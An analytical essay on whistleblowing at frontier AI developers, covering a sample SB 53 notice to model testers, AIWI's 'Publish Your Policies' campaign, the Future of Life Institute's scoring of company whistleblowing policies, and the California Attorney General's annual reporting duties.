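> Your job includes managing the risk of serious incidents with our models, so a California law called SB 53 protects you starting today, 1 March 2027, even while we are still training the model. You may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from our work. There must be a significant risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without human supervision. You may also report that we have broken SB 53. You need good reasons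 for your belief, but not proof. You may tell your manager, [name] on the safety team, the California Attorney General or a federal authority, and you do not have to tell us first. We have no anonymous channel yet, but you can call the Attorney General's hotline on [number]. We may not punish you for such a report, and nothing you have signed prevents you from making one. SB 53 does not protect posts on social media, or reports to journalists or outside safety organisations, including those we work with. It may not protect you after you leave. If the danger is smaller, California law may protect your report only if you have good reason to believe that we have broken a law or regulation.

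A company lawyer might object that a summary like this simplifies the law and could mislead someone. For example, it uses "significant risk" in place of the statute's "foreseeable and material risk", a phrase no court seems to have interpreted. The company could attach the full statute for the exact wording, but few testers would work out their legal position from the statute alone.

The last paragraph might discourage some people from speaking. Leaving it out would be worse, because a tester could read the promise of protection, take her results to an evaluator she works with, and lose her job with no claim under SB 53. METR advises staff to consult a lawyer before they report to an authority or use an internal channel, and says many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. A company might not want that advice in its notice, but it would help a tester whose case falls near one of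 the limits.

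## What companies and governments publish about internal reporting

People outside a company, including anyone deciding whether to work there, don't receive its notices to staff, so they can judge its reporting system only from what it publishes. A company can publish its reporting policy, which sets out who may report what, to whom, and what should happen next. It can also publish how many concerns people raised, how it handled them and what followed, which is called outcome reporting.

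| Reader | What a published policy helps them check | What outcome reporting helps them check |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Which concerns the channel accepts, without having to ask a manager | Whether earlier reports led to any action |
| Job applicant | How the company's promises compare with a rival's | How many people left the company after making a report |
| Regulator | Whether the policy includes what the law requires, such as monthly updates | Whether the company met its own deadlines |
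| Member of the public | Whether the policy covers dangers that break no law | Whether anyone uses the channel |

Outsiders cannot learn from a published policy or a count of reports how many dangers staff noticed and kept to themselves. They also cannot judge whether a company was right to dismiss a concern about a model, because that depends on test results they rarely see. Since the company writes both documents, outsiders need an audit or a leak to learn whether it followed its policy and counted reports honestly.

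SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel, but they do not have to publish its rules or its results.

### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

AIWI launched a campaign urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies on 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Of the six developers that AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its policy, which it did after the row over its exit agreements. The other five were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral.

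The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sets out two levels of request. At Level 1, a company publishes the full policy, including who is protected, how investigations work, how long they take and which outside authorities staff may approach. A bare statement that a policy exists, with a hotline number, does not count. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as:

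- the number of reports it received and resolved;
- the share of reports that were anonymous;
- retaliation complaints, and the share of reporters who later left;
- how satisfied reporters were with the process;
- survey evidence that staff know, understand and trust the system.

AIWI asks every AI company to meet Level 1 as a minimum and to work towards Level 2.

One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The letter is not public, so it is unclear what the company objected to. AIWI had also contacted the company's employees about the campaign, and the company may have objected to that more than to the request to publish.

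### Which companies publish now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI developers, found that two of nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy by 3 June 2026. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Meta told the institute that it has a whistleblower policy for staff and is developing another procedure for catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Meta's public code of conduct mentions the policy but does not link to it. Mistral says publicly that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, which would not meet AIWI's Level 1. The institute found no public policy from xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

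In its 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google counted its code of conduct as a public whistleblowing policy, but the institute does not. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless told Fortune (2025) that Google's transparency about its policy was an example of progress. He may have meant the survey answers, which reveal more than the code. A tester considering a job at Google DeepMind still cannot read the rules that would apply to her.

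No developer in the index publishes regular outcome reports. Anthropic has come closest. AIWI notes that the company informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel in a review with METR, and that its policy commits it to monitoring and reviewing compliance. Anthropic has not committed to publishing the results.

### How the AI Safety Index scores whistleblowing

The institute uses three indicators. For the first, transparency, it sorts companies by whether they publish nothing, fragments of their policy or the full policy. Among companies that publish the full policy, it distinguishes those that make every relevant detail accessible from those that also report outcomes.

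The second indicator measures the policy's quality on 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10. The institute drew most of them from the EU Whistleblower Directive and two sets of international guidelines, and added some specific to AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protections, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

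| Company | Quality score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Its own survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Its own survey answers and a public harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | Its own survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Public code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | Brief public statements |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None found |
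| Z.ai | 0.0 | None found |

The leading companies do well on reporting channels and badly on oversight. All nine scored 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, and Meta was the only one to score anything for training staff. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 on AI safety because its policy covers matters such as deceiving outside evaluators. It scored 3 on investigations, partly because it sets no deadlines.

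A score of 0 can mean that a company has no policy or that the institute found no information. So DeepSeek's staff might be better protected than its score suggests, but an applicant would be unwise to assume this.

Scores based on survey answers need particular caution because the institute cannot verify the answers. Google reported no changes in 2026, so its score rests on its 2025 answers. That year, the survey asked about disclosures to outsiders, giving journalists as an example, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all claimed to protect such disclosures fully. On the 2026 item about disclosures to the media, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. The institute does not explain individual scores, but it was able to check OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims against published policy text. A company can apparently gain points by describing its policy favorably and keeping the text private.

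The institute did not accept all of Google's answers. Google said it acknowledges reports within seven days, but the institute gave it 0 on that item. The institute's results also contain an arithmetic error. Google has 10 on each of the four AI safety items but 9 for the group. If the four item scores are right, Google's overall score should be about 5.8, which would put it in first place even though it has no published policy.

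Even a score based on a published policy can be misleading. For example, OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports promptly and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines do not apply to AI safety concerns.

The third indicator covers a company's reporting culture and record, including past retaliation and the use of nondisclosure agreements. As a benchmark, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It does not score this indicator separately. Reviewers use the evidence to grade each company on governance as a whole, which also includes its legal structure. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C–, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D–. The other four companies failed.

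A company's record matters as well as its policy, and a tester who read only Meta's quality score would miss its record. Reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. According to the institute, an arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

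The index and the campaign are not fully independent. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, and Russell both backs the campaign and sits on the index's review panel. Their agreement that companies should publish more is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups, though the overlap does not make their findings wrong.

### The arguments over publication

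AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because these contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. This is convincing for the policies themselves, since a rival learns nothing useful about a model from reading that a company acknowledges reports within two days. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, guards valuable technical secrets and still publishes its policy. Heineken and the Dutch bank ABN Amro also publish theirs.

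The claim is less convincing for outcome reporting. Suppose a developer disclosed that in May it had investigated a concern about an unreleased model's hacking capabilities. Competitors would learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do, and managers might guess who had raised the concern. The company could avoid most of these risks by publishing yearly totals in broad categories. If it received very few reports, it could combine several years or write "fewer than five".

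#### Misuse of hotlines

A company might fear that publishing its hotline's address would attract pranks, customer complaints and false accusations from rivals. A quick first check of each message would be better than putting the form behind a staff login, which would exclude former employees along with outsiders and could reveal who had sent a report. If the hotline received 1,000 irrelevant messages a year and each took three minutes to dismiss, the work would take 50 hours. Meta already links to its hotline publicly, so it evidently considers the burden tolerable.

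#### Legal exposure

Company lawyers have a more serious worry, that publishing could help people sue the company. An investor could quote a published promise that the company broke, and an employee claiming retaliation could use published figures to argue that her case was part of a pattern.

Keeping the policy private gives a company only limited protection, since employees can already quote an internal policy in court. The company can also reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises. But its lawyers might weaken those promises before publication, which would leave staff worse off. Outsiders can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last, as they could when OpenAI dropped its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters.

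The legal risk from publishing outcome figures is harder to avoid, because staff often most need the figures that would most embarrass the company. A company that publishes voluntarily may therefore leave out retaliation complaints. This is a good argument for legally requiring companies to publish a standard set of figures, which would also keep careful companies from looking worse than secretive ones.

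#### Policies written for show

Transformer wondered how much of OpenAI's 2024 policy was public relations, given that it followed a damaging scandal. AIWI accepts that a published policy can be weak and that managers can ignore a strong one. It cites Volkswagen as a company that published its policy in response to earlier misconduct.

Even a policy written for show gives critics something specific to criticize. In December 2025, Transformer objected that OpenAI's legal team handled reports, and the version published the next month put the compliance department in charge. The Information described the revision as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic, which had published its own policy a few weeks earlier, and suggested that other developers might feel pressure to follow. Public criticism and competition may both have contributed to the revision, but SB 53 had also come into force 11 days before it appeared,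 and OpenAI had probably been drafting it for some time. Five months later, no other company in the index had published a policy, so the pressure on them cannot have been very strong.

### Outcome reporting in other industries

Companies outside AI fairly often publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54%, or about 38, did so, mostly in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that publish such figures yearly.

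Governments also publish information about internal reporting. The SEC reports to Congress each year on its whistleblower programme for the financial markets. Its 2021 report showed that most successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, which nobody could have learned from the companies' policies. That finding leaves out people whose companies dealt with the problem and people who gave up.

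### Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

A company that receives few reports may have few problems, or its staff may be too frightened to report them. A developer with one serious problem, reported by a tester, would publish a count of one, and so would a developer with ten serious problems whose staff reported only one of them.

The best-known evidence comes from Stubben and Welch's 2020 study of internal whistleblowing systems. According to AIWI, they analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more internal reports tended to have fewer government fines and serious lawsuits later, and to pay smaller amounts.

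If reports mainly reflected how much wrongdoing a firm had, firms with more reports would probably face more lawsuits, not fewer. A plausible explanation is that staff at better-run firms are more willing to speak up, and that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. But the study is observational, so it can't establish that more reports cause fewer lawsuits. Good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

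The finding may not apply to warnings about dangerous models. A firm that receives thousands of reports about matters such as harassment and expenses has enough data to distinguish a real change in volume from chance. An AI developer might, by chance, receive three reports of catastrophic danger one year and none the next. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether internal reporting works when the danger breaks no law and has not yet hurt anyone.

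Other figures can make a low count of reports easier to interpret. If a company received one report and an independent survey found that 90% of its testers knew and trusted the channel, the count would be fairly reassuring. If only 30% trusted it, the same count would be a warning sign. The share of anonymous reports is less helpful by itself, because a high share could mean that staff are afraid to give their names or that they trust the company not to try to identify them.

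### The California Attorney General's annual report

SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report from 1 January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the first annual report is due on that day or later in 2027.

The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. These exclusions are sensible, but they could remove most of the detail if the office receives few reports. Even a short description of a dangerous skill might identify the model, the company and the tester who found the problem.

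The larger omission is any concern that never reaches the Attorney General, including those that staff take only to their managers, a company's anonymous channel or a federal authority. The requirement also excludes reports from employees with no safety role, even if section 1102.5 protects them. The Act also does not require the Attorney General to say whether a company fixed the problem or punished the person who reported it.

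Suppose covered employees at all the frontier developers raise 40 concerns in a year, 36 of them only inside their companies, two with federal agencies and two with the Attorney General. The report would cover only the two raised with the Attorney General, and a legislator could not tell from it whether the companies had addressed or ignored the other 38.

Most of the missing information should already be in the disclosures that large frontier developers must make to their officers and directors every quarter. The legislature could require the developers to also send the Attorney General yearly totals, with the number of covered employees and retaliation complaints. The Attorney General could then publish combined figures for the whole industry without revealing which company received which report.
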